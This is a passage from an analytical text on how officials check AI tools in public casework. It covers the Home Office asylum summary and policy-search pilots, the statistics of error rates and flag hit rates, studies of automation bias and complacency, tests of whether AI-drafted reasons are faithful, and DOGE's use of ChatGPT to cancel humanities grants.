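Technical specialists read every summary before any official saw it. They removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. If a removed summary saves no time, the average saving over all cases falls from 23 minutes to about 21. Counting the specialists' time would reduce the saving further, but the evaluation doesn't report how long they took. The Home Office wrote that it needed a larger sample and the full costs of deployment to judge value for money.

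The designers left source links out of the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple, and some officials said that without the links the summaries saved little time.

Only 26 users answered the survey after the first trial. Six answered after the second, so the Home Office left those results out. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, 65% wanted to keep using the tool, and 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. If this figure comes from the same survey, it represents six people, which is a reason to investigate further but weak evidence of how confident officials are in general.

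It is also unclear how the tool saved time. The Home Office says officials must still read all the evidence. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, objects that the 23 minutes would have been spent reading the transcript, so officials save them only to the extent that the summary replaces it. He may be right, but the Home Office intended the tool partly for officials who return to a case and need to refresh their memory. Those who have already read the whole transcript could skip a second reading without missing any evidence. The department could find out where the time was saved by recording which pages officials open and for how long, with and without a summary.

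### Why "no effect on decision quality" is a weak finding

The Home Office took a dip sample of decisions from both groups. Reviewers upheld a similar share in each, and none of the faults they found was reported as related to the tool. The department concluded that the tool had neither improved nor worsened decisions.

The officials in the pilot saw only summaries that a specialist had already approved. The pilot therefore tested AI summaries combined with a full expert check, and its result doesn't apply to a service without that check. If the researchers in the American experiment with 125 caseworkers had removed all the wrong suggestions beforehand, the chatbot would have appeared only to help.

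The Home Office looked for over-reliance by holding 11 interviews with users after the second trial. Nobody felt that the summary had influenced their decisions or could do so. People are poor judges of whether something has influenced them, as the junior lawyers in the German dice experiment showed. The pilot could have tested for influence directly by giving two groups of officials different summaries of the same interview.

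The sample was also too small. The evaluation doesn't say how many decisions the reviewers checked, but we can work out what they could have detected if they had checked all 429 logged cases. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ cases and an error rate of p, the smallest difference that a study will reliably detect is roughly

2.8 × √( p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

The factor 2.8 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 10% of decisions contain a serious error without the tool, the result is

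2.8 × √( 0.1 × 0.9 × (1/334 + 1/95) ) = 0.098

or about 10 percentage points. The tool could therefore have come close to doubling the error rate, and the study might well have missed it. The formula is even slightly generous. It assumes similar variation in both groups, and a more exact calculation for a tool that makes decisions worse gives 11 or 12 points.

A starting error rate of 10% may also be far too low. The National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025), as quoted by the Electronic Immigration Network, a British immigration-law information service, reports that 42% of sampled asylum decisions had significant or fail errors in the year to May 2025. A higher error rate makes a difference harder to detect, and so does a smaller sample. The table's sample of 50 cases per group is only an illustration.

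| Decisions checked (test and comparison) | Error rate without the tool | Smallest difference reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| 334 and 95 | 10% | 10 points |
| 334 and 95 | 42% | 16 points |
| 50 and 50 | 10% | 17 points |
| 50 and 50 | 42% | 28 points |

Even these figures assume that the cases are independent. The 95 comparison cases came from only 15 officials in each trial, and one careless official could have affected several of them. To detect a rise from 10% to 13%, the Home Office would have needed to check about 1,600 decisions in each group.

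None of this shows that the tool did harm. Even if reviewers had checked every logged case and found errors in exactly 10% of both groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have run from about 7 percentage points worse to 7 points better. The evaluation lists the pilots' small size as a limitation, and its summary says that the tools "did not appear" to affect decision quality, but its conclusion states without qualification that the summarisation tool "did not impact on decision quality".

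The Home Office also found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but acknowledged that it had too few cases to test all the characteristics that matter. It recommended continuous monitoring and a full evaluation after deployment.

### The rollout and the 45 failures

The department made the summarisation tool available to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. A week before, in *Asylum*, Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, answered a parliamentary question about error rates by giving the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%. Another MP asked how the department would stop inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied on 28 April that the tool had gone live the day before and that officials had to read all the evidence. He also cited existing quality checks and said that the department was still setting out its approach to evaluation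 and feedback. He did not mention any check of summaries before use, although the pilot had depended on one.

Specialists checked some summaries afterwards. Illingworth traces the results to the Home Office's replies to a freedom of information request. Of 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 failed. The other 19 have no reported result, and nobody outside the department seems to know why. The 45 failures are 22% of all the summaries, or 24% of the 184 with a result. If the other 19 had also failed, the failure rate would be 32%.

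For 45 failures in 203 summaries, the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 28%, assuming the specialists chose the summaries at random. If they looked for difficult cases, the true failure rate could be lower, and if they took whatever was convenient, it could be higher or lower.

Summaries that fail or that someone flags go to a second review. Reviewers failed 30 of the 56 summaries at this stage, which is 15% of the original 203 (interval 11% to 20%). The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, uses both figures and calls them significantly higher than the pilot's 9%.

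The 22% is clearly higher than the 9%, but the difference is less clear for the 15%. The Home Office hasn't published the number of summaries behind the 9%. If it was about 370, leaving roughly 334 after the removals, the gap between 9% and 15% is at the edge of what chance could explain. The better estimate of faulty summaries is 15% if the second review corrects the first reviewers' mistakes, and 22% if it checks whether a fault persists after a repair.

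The two stages of testing also used different definitions of a bad summary. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. After the rollout, according to a Home Office reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary failed if specialists found it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gave it 2 or less for consistency with the facts in the transcript. Relevance, one of the five criteria on the form, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts in the interview, but a low score for relevance doesn't make a summary fail.

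This is a serious flaw in the test. The two-sentence summary of Ms Lind's file would presumably score well for consistency, since both sentences are true, and a reviewer might call it useful for orientation because it tells an official roughly what the case was about. It could pass without mentioning the doctor or the request for day shifts. A reviewer could still call a summary "not useful" because of an omission, so the 45 failures may include some of these cases. But the failure rate probably understates how often summaries leave out something important, and publishing the relevance scores would show by how much.

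### How many summaries did anyone check?

The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* estimates that the specialists checked 0.3% of all summaries generated between April and July. The Home Office handles an average of 17,515 cases a month, so it would have handled about 70,000 in four months, and the 203 summaries checked are 0.3% of that. But handling a case doesn't always mean summarising an interview, and the department hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. If it produced 7,000, the specialists checked 2.9%.

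A random sample of 203 gives nearly the same margin of error for 7,000 summaries as for 70,000, so the low share checked doesn't make the failure rate unreliable. But checking afterwards can't replace the pilot's check of every summary. Even with only 7,000 summaries, a failure rate of 15% would mean about 1,050 bad ones, and the specialists would have found 30 of them.

Officials can report bad summaries by email, but according to Illingworth, the inbox received only seven reports in four months. He notes that voluntary channels always miss some problems. The gap between errors and reports is so large, though, that officials must often have failed to notice the errors, corrected them without telling anyone, or ignored the summaries altogether. Each explanation calls for a different response. To find out which is right, the department could ask officials to spend a few weeks marking every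 summary they use as correct or faulty.

### The ministers' case and the critics' case

According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a Home Office spokesperson defended the tools to WIRED by saying that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use AI only to help them navigate interview records and policy information. The spokesperson also said that the department regularly monitors the tools' performance and will publish updated evaluations.

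If officials read every transcript in full, they may notice what the summary left out. Critics who call the tool "ChatGPT in asylum decisions" tend to overlook this safeguard. But it depends on officials reading as carefully with a summary as they did without one, which the pilot didn't measure. The department's routine quality check covers whether the official considered all the documents. It doesn't cover the summary, so it can't show whether the summary affected how the official understood them.

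The department checks a small number of summaries after use, under a rule that lets important omissions pass. The Open Rights Group overstates the problem when it claims that there is "no quality assurance" for the summaries, since the same list of findings includes the specialists' dip sampling.

The group also questions whether the tools have made the system more efficient. It found that the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the mean time from interview to decision was 29% longer. These figures are hard to reconcile with a large gain in speed, but they don't show that the tool slowed caseworkers down. The number of people waiting for an initial decision halved in the year to June, according to WIRED, so there may have been fewer cases to decide, and those left may have been more difficult. Staffing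 could also have changed. A fair test would have introduced the tool in some units a few months before others and compared them, but this is no longer possible because every caseworker was given access in the same month.

Returning to the old process would not guarantee good decisions either. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that inspectors examined asylum casework between June and December 2025, before the summarisation tool's rollout, and found that the quality of the casework had fallen to an "unacceptable level". They attributed this partly to a strong focus on productivity. That focus is also a reason for caution about the tool, because an official under pressure to decide more cases has a stronger incentive to read the summary instead of the transcript.

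The Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. The argument for an audit is strong because the department removed the check that had protected the pilot, and its own sample then found more failures under a definition more lenient about omissions. The argument for suspension is less clear-cut because nobody has published a comparison between decisions made with unchecked summaries and decisions made without them. The Home Office could instead go back to checking every summary until that comparison exists. Checking would take up some of the 23 minutes saved, and if it took up all of them, there would be little reason to keep the tool.

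Outsiders can't settle the question with the available documents. The department has not published the prompt, and in June 2026 the information regulator decided that the department was entitled to withhold material about the pilot evaluation (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Ministers have said that they plan no independent audit because the tools are still in early deployment. Last year the borders inspector called the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools "varied". A campaigner at the Open Rights Group told WIRED that the inspector has asked the group for more information while planning next year's inspections. The tools may also be unlawful, according to a legal opinion commissioned by the group.

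### The policy search tool

The Home Office's second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers officials' questions about conditions in an applicant's country of origin by finding and summarising the department's own policy notes. It also writes new text, so it can leave out or distort facts in the same ways. However, a misleading answer about one country could affect many applicants, so an error can have wider effects than one in a case summary.

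The pilot ran from October to December 2024 with 50 officials in the test group and 30 in the comparison group, who logged 270 and 214 cases. The tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries. Of the 39 people who answered the survey, 79% were confident that its answers represented the policy notes accurately, but only 54% said they would continue to use it. Some saw no advantage over searching the notes directly. The sample of decisions again showed no clear difference in quality, but it had the same limits on what it could detect. The more even groups made a difference slightly easier to detect. At an error rate of 10%, checking every logged case would reliably have detected a difference of about 8 points.

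The department gave the tool to all asylum decision-makers in July 2025. In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it with the country policy team. By August, his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped. The Open Rights Group says the text the tool generates has no equivalent quality control. The department could still add one fairly easily because, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, it logs every question officials ask. Specialists could take a random sample of those questions, write their own answers from the policy notes and compare them with the tool's.

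In July 2026 a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused a Moroccan woman and her child asylum. WIRED didn't say whether either tool was involved, so the case isn't evidence against them. But it shows that a test of the search tool should first check whether every document the tool cites exists and supports the answer.

Both tools will probably need new tests soon. The Open Rights Group says they use OpenAI's GPT-4o, while WIRED says they use GPT-4, from 2023, and reports that OpenAI will retire GPT-4 in January. A replacement could leave out different facts from the same transcript. If the department has kept the 203 transcripts and the reviewers' marks, it can run the new model on them and see whether it does better. Ideally, the test would take place before any official uses the new model and would count poor relevance as a reason to fail a summary.

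## Handling files that the system has flagged

A flag shows only that a file matched a pattern, as Ms Lind's did when holiday pay made her payslip run past her last day. That flag was easy to clear up because the official had two dates to compare. Other flags come from a model that scores each file by how closely it resembles past files in which officials found something wrong. These are harder to check because the file may contain no single fact that the official can look up.

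The label on a flag can mislead too. The UK Home Office has a tool that screens couples for sham marriages, and its results include a "fail", which sounds like the result of an investigation but is what triggers one. In *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*, the legal charity Public Law Project questions whether a person always reviews the fails before an investigation begins.

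### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose Ms Lind's agency has 10,000 files, and 1% of them contain an irregularity, such as undeclared wages. The system flags 80% of these files and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Irregular | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged files, or about 14%, are irregular. Six out of seven flagged claimants have done nothing wrong, because sound files are so numerous that 5% of them far outnumber 80% of the irregular ones. An official who has heard that the system "catches 80% of irregularities" may well mistake that figure for the chance that a flagged file is irregular.

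The share of flags that are right is the hit rate. If b is the share of files that are irregular, c the share of those that the system catches and f the share of sound files that it wrongly flags, then

hit rate = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

The hit rate depends heavily on b, the share of files that are irregular, which isn't a property of the system. If 10% of the files were irregular, the same system would have a hit rate of 64%. If a supplier tested it on a collection in which half the files were irregular, the hit rate would be 94%. An agency that buys the system because of that 94% will get a lower hit rate if fewer than half of its own files are irregular, even if the supplier reported the test honestly.

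A hit rate of 14% is still useful, because an official who picked files at random would find an irregularity in only 1% of them. That justifies opening a flagged file, but it is a very bad reason to stop someone's benefit.

At a given false alert rate, the rarer the thing a system looks for, the larger the share of its alerts that are wrong. Biometric Update's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* describes Home Office guidance under which false alerts should generally be 0.1% of comparisons or lower. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reports that trials at the port of Holyhead scanned 10,264 faces and produced two positive alerts. If each face counts as one comparison, a system running exactly at the 0.1% limit would produce about ten false alerts from that many faces. Even if both positive alerts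 were right, about five in six alerts would then be wrong. The actual trials may have done much better, but the 0.1% limit doesn't guarantee it.

### How a flag steers the search

An official who opens a flagged file will usually look first for whatever the flag is about, which in Ms Lind's case means checking the payslips. If the official has fifteen minutes and spends ten ruling out undeclared work, only five are left for the other documents, including the emails.

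The flag on Ms Lind's file was a false alarm, and the official refused her claim because of a mistake on a different point. The agency may still count the case as evidence that the system works if its reports count refusals among flagged files.

Checking flagged files more thoroughly than others can make a useless flag look accurate. Suppose a thorough check would find some minor fault, such as a missing signature, in 20% of all files, flagged or not. Officials check the 575 flagged files thoroughly and find faults in 115. They only glance at the others and notice faults in 2%. Flagged files then appear ten times as likely to contain a fault, but only because officials checked them more thoroughly.

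The problem gets worse if the agency uses its findings to decide which applications to check next. Suppose two nationalities each submit 5,000 applications, 100 of them irregular. The agency checks 2,000 applications from the first group and finds 40 irregular ones, then checks 500 from the second and finds 10. Someone who compares the totals will conclude that the first group is four times as risky and keep checking it four times as often, with the same result next year. Comparing findings per check would expose the mistake, since both rates are 2%, but only if officials check both groups equally thoroughly.

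Critics raised a version of this objection to the Home Office's visa streaming tool, which sorted applications into categories such as red and green. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2019) argued that it was unfair to treat a new applicant harshly because previous offenders shared their nationality, and that a red rating brought more scrutiny and a higher chance of refusal. The Electronic Immigration Network (EIN) quotes the department as replying that it had always used processes to allocate cases efficiently. Even if it had, allocation decides who gets a thorough check, and thorough checks produce the findings that later seem to justify the allocation. The Home Office agreed to withdraw the tool in 2020 under threat of litigation.

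### Files without a flag

In the example, 20 of the 9,425 unflagged files are irregular, or about one in 470. An agency with few staff could reasonably spend less time looking for undeclared wages in these files. But it would be a mistake to treat them as sound in every other respect. The system doesn't test for contradictions like the one on page 41, so the lack of a flag is no evidence that a file is free of them.

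Suppose that before an agency introduced the system, its officials caught 40 of 100 files with undeclared wages, and 40 of another 100 files in which an employer's own documents contradicted its reply. The system now flags 80 of the 100 files with undeclared wages. Officials catch all 80 but no longer read unflagged files. The total is still 80, but they hardly ever find a contradiction that would have helped a claimant. A report that covers only undeclared wages will show that detection has doubled.

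Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, call this lapse in attention complacency, which means not monitoring a system closely enough because it seems to be working. They distinguish it from automation bias partly because it also occurs when a system fails to give advice when it should. They cite a laboratory study in which participants had to spot faulty recommendations from a system that had previously worked well. All of them were complacent to some extent, because they didn't look at enough of the available information. *Computer Says No* also points out that employers expect faster decisions from staff who get such a system, and skipping unflagged files is an obvious way to decide faster.

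### A hotline that displayed the wrong scores

However, officials don't always follow a flag. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined what happened when a fault gave a US child welfare hotline the wrong scores. The tool was a statistical model from 2016, before agencies had language models, but the study is valuable because the calls were real and the staff didn't know about the fault.

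Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Starting in August 2016, they also saw a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from records such as earlier contact with welfare services and criminal history. If a child scored 18 or higher for the risk of removal from home, the call was labelled "mandatory" for investigation, and the worker could close it only with a supervisor's approval.

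The county later discovered that database queries had returned zeros for some facts that were in the records. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what the workers had done up to December 2017.

Workers investigated 66% of the calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those whose recalculated score didn't justify the label. The 66% includes the wrongly labelled calls, so the gap in investigation rates between correctly and wrongly labelled calls was wider than nine points.

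Workers did even better with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Among calls that should have been mandatory, the investigation rate hardly changed with the displayed score, even when that score was more than 12 points too low. Workers still investigated around 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores.

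The workers still took the tool into account. For calls that deserved the mandatory label, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. The visits suggest that the workers were right to depart from the low scores. In the 11 to 15 band, social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigations in that band.

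This is strong evidence against requiring staff to follow the score. That requirement would have sent investigators to every wrongly labelled family and left children with falsely low scores without a safeguard. It is weaker evidence that the wrong labels did no harm, because workers still investigated most of the wrongly labelled calls, and nobody knows how many they would have investigated without the label.

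A "wrong" score here is one that differs from the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction. The records used in the recalculation had sometimes changed since the call, for instance when a different adult was identified as the perpetrator, though De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. The outcomes cover only the calls that workers investigated. The model has the same limitation because it learned partly from past removals, which could happen only after an investigation. A family that the county investigated more often therefore had more chances to appear dangerous.

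The researchers think the workers coped because they could still hear the caller's account and find the missing facts in the original records. The workers had also been trained to decide without a score, so someone hired after 2016 might not have done as well.

### Polish job centres

Polish officials almost never departed from a score, at least on paper. In 2014 the government introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the system used 24 pieces of information from registration and an interview. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* reports that about 33% of people were placed in the third profile. This profile was meant for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, but in practice job centres had little to offer them.

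Officials could reject the computer's choice, but early statistics indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. They mostly lacked the time to consider the result in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the government had also promoted the tool as "objective" in contrast to officials' "subjective" assessments. This probably made it harder for officials to disagree with the result.

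It is hard to believe that the override rate was low because the tool was usually right. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The national audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to the third profile. The government decided to scrap the system by December 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against it.

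The 1% probably understates how often officials disagreed. Officials recorded interview answers by choosing from a list, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. An official who wanted a different profile could choose a different obstacle without an override appearing in the statistics. AlgorithmWatch reports that some decisions may have been adjusted to what the unemployed person expected, while in many areas the computer in effect decided. An agency that monitors overrides should therefore also log changes to the score's inputs.

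Hotline call workers rejected 34% of the mandatory labels, a much higher rate than in the Polish job centres, even though they needed a supervisor's approval. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but workload may explain much of the gap. The county could investigate only a limited number of families, so accepting every label would have created work that it had no staff to do, whereas accepting the profile in a Polish job centre finished the task.

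### Explaining a rejection but not an acceptance

The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which picks out people's records and recommends what immigration action an official should consider next. Privacy International, a campaign group, received user guides and training materials after a year of freedom of information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials have to explain why when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

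Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day, a quarter of them are wrong, and each rejection requires an explanation that takes three minutes to write. Rejecting the 15 wrong ones adds 45 minutes of work that the official could avoid by accepting everything. A backlog can therefore lead officials to start accepting wrong recommendations even if they don't trust the tool.

In a dispute over how much it had to disclose, the Home Office told the information regulator, the ICO, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). Accepting a recommendation doesn't start the action, because an official still has to enter it in the main casework system. The tool is "not trained", so it doesn't learn from officials' past choices as the hotline's model could. The department checks its data and rules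 once a year using random samples.

It is reassuring that the extra step gives officials another chance to stop a mistake, and that a tool that doesn't learn can't absorb their habits by itself. But the department's encouragement doesn't remove the three minutes an official needs to give an explanation. The absence of targets doesn't help much either, because the incentive comes from the time saved. The yearly sample, as the department describes it, tests the data and the rules, but not whether officials notice when a recommendation is wrong.

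Asking for explanations of rejections is defensible because they give the people who write the rules a list of possible mistakes, while sixty notes a day that read "agreed" would be worthless. The department could keep that benefit with less effort by offering a short menu of reasons, or it could require reasons for acceptances as well.

The two sides also disagree about what the tool does. Privacy International says that the training materials mention recommendations about the EU Settlement Scheme, bail conditions and deportations. The Home Office says that the tool recommends only which cases to prioritise, not whether to grant an application or bail. The ICO accepted the department's description, but it was deciding what the public could see, not whether officials review recommendations properly. In August 2025, Privacy International (2025) complained formally to the regulator about IPIC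 and a second tool, arguing that migrants appear to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review. The Home Office could answer much of the complaint by publishing how often officials accept recommendations that its own checks found to be wrong.

### What to do with a flag

The official should first see the reason for the flag, with a link to the records behind it. An official can check "Stated last day 3 March; payslip covers period to 10 March" in a minute, but can't check "High risk: 17". Language models can also attach a written explanation to a flag, and a chatbot has been used to mark grants for cancellation, but fluent text doesn't necessarily help. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that showing call workers the facts behind the score might have exposed the false zeros, or might have persuaded them that they didn't need to open the original records. A sentence such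 as "claimant may have concealed a further week of work" could also discourage officials from opening the records, because it interprets the discrepancy for them when the two dates would be enough.

The screen should also state the hit rate for that type of flag, for instance "about 1 in 7 files flagged for this reason contain an irregularity". Officials are unlikely to work this out themselves, given how badly the caseworkers in the American chatbot experiment judged their tool's accuracy. Officials who see that the flags are usually wrong may dismiss them unread and miss the 80 real cases. The hit rate should therefore come with an instruction to check the stated ground, and then to read the rest of the file as if there had been no flag.

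To know the hit rate, the agency has to record separately whether each check confirmed the ground for the flag, found a different problem or found no problem. Only the first is a hit. The agency would record Ms Lind's flag as a false alarm, whatever happened to her claim.

The agency also has to put a random selection of unflagged files through the same check, ideally mixed with flagged ones so that the checkers can't tell which is which. If 20 of 9,425 unflagged files are irregular, a random check of 500 would find about one, and there is a 35% chance that it would find none. Finding none would still be useful, because it would mean that the true rate is probably below 0.6%, or at most about 57 missed files. Since the system caught 80, it would then probably be catching at least about 58% of irregularities. The same 500 checks would also reveal more common faults that the system was not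 designed to find.

Finally, officials need a way to correct the record that caused a false flag, or the same person will be flagged again. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* describes a border watchlist system, introduced by the Home Office in October 2024, in which staff could no longer correct records themselves. Inaccurate information led to people being wrongly held for extra checks. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that no longer had the power to act on them. Staff had also been told to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting. The department later set up a temporary reporting system, which staff used to raise more than 6,500 incidents by March 2026, and around 5,000 incorrect records were removed.

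## Checking a draft statement of reasons

A flag points an official to one part of a file, whereas draft reasons cover the whole case, and the agency sends them to the applicant as its own. The law often requires an agency to give reasons, and most people who receive them will assume they explain how the official reached the decision. If AI drafted the reasons, that assumption can be wrong even if every sentence is true.

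### A model can argue for either outcome

Reasons that an official writes herself are a rough record of her thinking, although people leave out hunches and tidy up their arguments afterwards. A language model can write reasons for whichever outcome someone asks for. From Ms Lind's file, it could produce either of these:

- "The claimant asked for day shifts on her doctor's advice and resigned only after her supervisor told her there were none."
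- "The claimant resigned without approaching anyone above her supervisor, although her employer had day shifts available."

A model can draft reasons for either of two outcomes, and an official who saw only one draft would have little reason to imagine the other. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) took questions with two possible answers, only one correct, and had a model write an argument for each.

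Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the factors that actually led to the conclusion. A model's explanation can be plausible without being faithful. When a model recommends a refusal and then explains it, the explanation is more generated text, and nothing guarantees that it gives the factors that produced the recommendation.

An agency can test whether a draft's stated reasons include what influenced the outcome by changing something that shouldn't affect it. Suppose it takes 200 files for which the model drafted a grant, adds a colleague's note reading "probably a refusal" to each, and runs them again. The model now drafts 30 refusals, but only six mention the note. The agency should also rerun the files without the note, because some outcomes will change by chance. If five become refusals without it, the note probably accounts for about 25 of the 30, and most of those drafts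 leave out what changed the outcome. Some models also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Those steps may help an official find a mistake, but the model generated them too, so the agency should test them the same way.

If every claim in Ms Lind's letter is correct and the official agrees with the conclusion, she has received a proper explanation, even if the model reached that conclusion in some other way. Faithfulness still matters, because a model that is harsher on one nationality could produce a defensible letter in every case when the files contain enough material for either outcome, as many do. Checking letters one at a time won't reveal this bias, so the agency needs the swap test.

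### Taking a refusal letter apart

The two-sentence draft in Ms Lind's case was short. A fuller version might read:

"You resigned on 3 March. Day shifts were available, and you did not ask for them. A person who resigns can receive benefit only if she had good cause and first tried to keep the job. Trying to keep the job includes raising the matter with senior management. You did not do this, so you did not try to keep your job. You found night work tiring, but this was not good cause."

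It contains eight claims, and they need different checks.

| Claim | Kind | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. She resigned on 3 March | Fact | Open the claim form and the employer's reply | Correct |
| 2. Day shifts were available | Fact | Find who said so and whether anyone disagreed | Disputed: page 8 against page 41 |
| 3. She did not ask for them | Fact | Search the whole file for a request | False: page 41 |
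| 4. She needs good cause and must first have tried to keep the job | Rule | Read the law in force | Correct |
| 5. Trying includes going to senior management | Rule | Find the provision | No such rule |
| 6. She did not go to senior management | Fact | Read the interview | Correct |
| 7. She therefore did not try to keep the job | Inference | Ask whether it follows from claims that passed | Fails without claim 5 |
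| 8. Her difficulties were not good cause | Weighing | List what the file contains on each side | Has to be redone |

A source link from claim 2 to page 8 would work, but as with the summary, it would confirm only that the employer made the claim.

No source link can support claim 3, because no single passage can show that the request is missing from the other 63 pages. The official has to search for it. If the file is searchable, searching for "shift" and "days" would find the email on page 41 in seconds, and one such request is enough to disprove the claim. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence that the claim is true, particularly if some pages are scans or handwritten notes. Refusals often include statements such as "you provided no evidence", which deserve more suspicion than statements about what a document contains.

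The invented rule in claim 5 is easy to miss because it looks like a harmless explanation of claim 4 and comes just before a true statement about what Ms Lind did. It also makes the inference in claim 7 valid. If the law required people to approach senior management, someone who hadn't done so would not have tried hard enough. An official who checks only whether the letter makes sense will therefore approve it. Without the invented rule, Ms Lind's email to her supervisor looks like an attempt to keep the job.

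The official cannot settle claim 8 by consulting any document, but can check whether the draft relies on the right evidence. This draft relies on "tiring", while the file contains dizziness, a near-fall beside a conveyor and a doctor's letter. The official has to make the final judgement. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* makes the general point that AI "lacks nuanced understanding and ethical judgment".

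Even if all eight claims were correct, the letter could still fail to address the strongest point in her favour. The official therefore also has to go through Ms Lind's arguments and look for the letter's response to each one. The draft does not address the doctor's advice.

If each of the eight checks takes a minute and a half, the official spends 12 minutes checking a letter that she might have written herself in 20. An official who is short of time should start with the claims that would reverse the decision if they were false, here claims 3 and 5. She can check the resignation date later, since nobody disputes it.

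### How small error rates add up

Many letters contain more than eight claims. Suppose a letter has 20, each with a 98% chance of being right, and an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that the whole letter is right is

0.98²⁰ = 0.67

so about one letter in three contains at least one error. The agency would have to get the error rate per claim down to about 0.26% for 95% of its letters to be free of errors.

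| Each claim right | Letters of 10 claims with no error | Letters of 20 claims with no error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

Real errors aren't independent. A model that misreads the employer's reply may get four claims wrong at once, and in Ms Lind's letter the invented rule led to a false inference. When errors cluster like this, fewer letters contain errors, but those letters contain more of them. If all 20 claims in a letter were always right or wrong together, 98% of letters would have no errors and 2% would be entirely wrong. If the errors were instead spread as evenly as possible, with never more than one in a letter, 60% of letters would have no errors. The 67% figure is a reasonable guide, but an agency should count the errors in its own letters.

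Many errors are trivial. If one in four could affect the outcome, each claim has a 0.5% chance of containing a serious error, and about 90% of letters would have no serious error. An agency that sends 1,000 letters a month would still send about 95 with one. If the official's check catches half of all errors, serious or trivial, the share of letters with no errors rises only from 67% to 82%. If it catches nine in ten, the share rises to 96%.

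The same arithmetic applies to letters that officials write without AI. An official who is right about 98% of the facts and rules in her letters also makes a mistake in one letter in three. The relevant comparison is between the errors left in her own letters and the errors left in AI drafts after she has checked them.

### The humanities grants

In early April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, museums and other organisations. The cancellations came from the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which wanted to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). McMahon (2026), a federal judge's ruling of 7 May 2026 in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, sets out how DOGE chose the grants.

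NEH staff had already rated grants as high, medium or low for their connection with DEI and related subjects, or as "not applicable". Justin Fox, one of two DOGE employees assigned to the agency, then looked for more grants to cancel among those marked "not applicable". He pasted short project descriptions from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and give an explanation in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

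ChatGPT answered yes for a project on how the plastics industry had influenced building codes, with an explanation that ended in "#DEI". It also answered yes for a new edition of ancient Roman laws, because the project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It gave the same answer for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, with the explanation that the work preserved and celebrated the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period.

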